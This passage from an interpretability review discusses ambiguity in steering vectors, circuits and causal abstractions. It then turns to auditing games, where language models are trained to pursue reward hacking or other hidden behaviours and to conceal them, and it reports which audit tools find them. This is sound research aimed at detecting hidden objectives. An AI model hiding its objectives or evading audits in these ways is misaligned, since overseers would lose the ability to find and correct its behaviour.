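and v + u steers the model just as v does. Language models usually have many such vectors u. The proof relies on a linear approximation, and J depends on the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

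Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in two models. Adding random vectors at right angles to a steering vector had little average effect on how strongly the outputs showed a trait. They also compared steering vectors from two methods. For sentiment in a Llama model, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions but led to similar scores. Two vectors that had little effect could also lead to similar scores, so the similarity is strong evidence only when both vectors clearly change the trait.

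### More than one mechanism

Trying to work out the whole algorithm that a network uses may not remove these ambiguities, because several algorithms can fit the same internals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to calculate XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to calculate XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right one is, then output 1 if either is true.

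The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to examine every circuit, meaning every part that connects inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that each calculated XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. A circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed the result of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm, so the interventions couldn't show which algorithm the network used.

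The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the width of the hidden layers increased from 2 neurons to 5. Training one network to calculate several logic gates reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern in five language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They used words of different frequencies to extract 75 circuits for copying a word from earlier in a sequence. The circuits had different connections but also worked on words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Different circuits can therefore be samples of the same mechanism, so finding two circuits doesn't show that a model has two ways of doing something.

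The number of possible explanations also depends on how freely we can translate activations into the steps of an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if any translation is allowed. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to untrained models with random weights. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses this problem as a question about what it means for a system to carry out a computation.

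If any translation from a network's internal states to Q-values is allowed, the claim that the network compares Q-values is as empty as the claim that an agent maximises some utility function over histories. Researchers can make the claim about Q-values testable by restricting the translation in advance, for example to linear functions. But this restriction assumes something about how networks encode information, and a network that encodes Q-values in another way might fail the test.

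Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a network even if it isn't unique. An engineer who wants to fix a robot's route may not need to know which explanation is correct, as long as the one they use predicts the effects of a repair. But someone who wants to know whether the robot compares values or follows a list of rules needs evidence that excludes one of those explanations.

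### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 auditing game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which is seeking high scores in ways its designers didn't intend, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human investigators discovered it.

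This result alone doesn't show how much access to internals helped. The same research introduced a method that needs no such access, in which the model writes the user's next message and may reveal there what it has learned to hide in its own answers. However, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools for reading activations have clearly helped in audits of models like this one. Narrow training can leave traces unrelated to the current prompt in a model's activations, and investigators can look for these.

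Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools for finding hidden behaviours more systematically, using 56 models. Each model was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, by one of two methods, and discouraged from confessing it, also by one of two methods. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to generate varied passages for the target model to continue, and did not need access to the target's internals.

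Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points for models trained more strongly against confessing. Steering models towards honesty was particularly unhelpful, with a success rate of 22.3%, because it often made them admit to faults they didn't have.

Examining a model's internals was most useful for suggesting what to ask. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but using chat alone, the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. The investigator then asked the model about AI policy and identified the behaviour from its answers in 8 of 16 runs.

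Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit for behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two variables were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed the variables, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They asked AI predictors whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations didn't make the predictions more accurate. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely indicated that one caused the other. The predictors could read activations but not change them, so this doesn't show that interventions would also have failed.

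A successful audit doesn't establish what a model values. *AuditBench* describes one of its hidden behaviours as secretly wanting users to become attached to the model. An investigator succeeds by matching that description, which the researchers wrote. The match shows that the investigator has found the behaviour the researchers trained into the model, but the model may steer conversations towards emotional topics without wanting attachment. We could test this by giving the model a way to increase a user's attachment without talking about emotions.

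### The same program with different goals

Even with a complete copy of an agent's program, we may not be able to tell which states of the world it will try to bring about. Suppose two robots, A and B, are in a room with ten coins and run identical programs that make each robot try to collect coins for itself.

| Outcome | Score for robot A | Score for robot B |
|---|---|---|
| A has all ten coins | 10 | 0 |
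| B has all ten coins | 0 | 10 |

These robots run the same program, but if a utility function assigns a number to each state of the world, they have different utility functions. In each robot's program, "itself" refers to that robot, so we need to know which robot is running the program to score an outcome. The same is true of two copies of an agent that each try to increase their own reward signal.

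The robots do have the same goal, "I have as many coins as possible", if we define utility over situations as each robot sees them instead of over states of the world. The choice between these definitions is about what to call a utility function. On either definition, we need to know which robot is running the program to predict who it will try to give the coins to.

The same ambiguity arises with probes. Suppose a researcher studies only robot A and finds activations that track how many coins A has. These activations could represent "coins that A has" or "coins that I have", which are always the same number in A's data. The researcher can distinguish the two by running the program in robot B. If the same activations now track B's coins, they represent "coins that I have". To find out which of the two the program pursues, the researcher could let B choose whether a coin goes to itself or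 to A.
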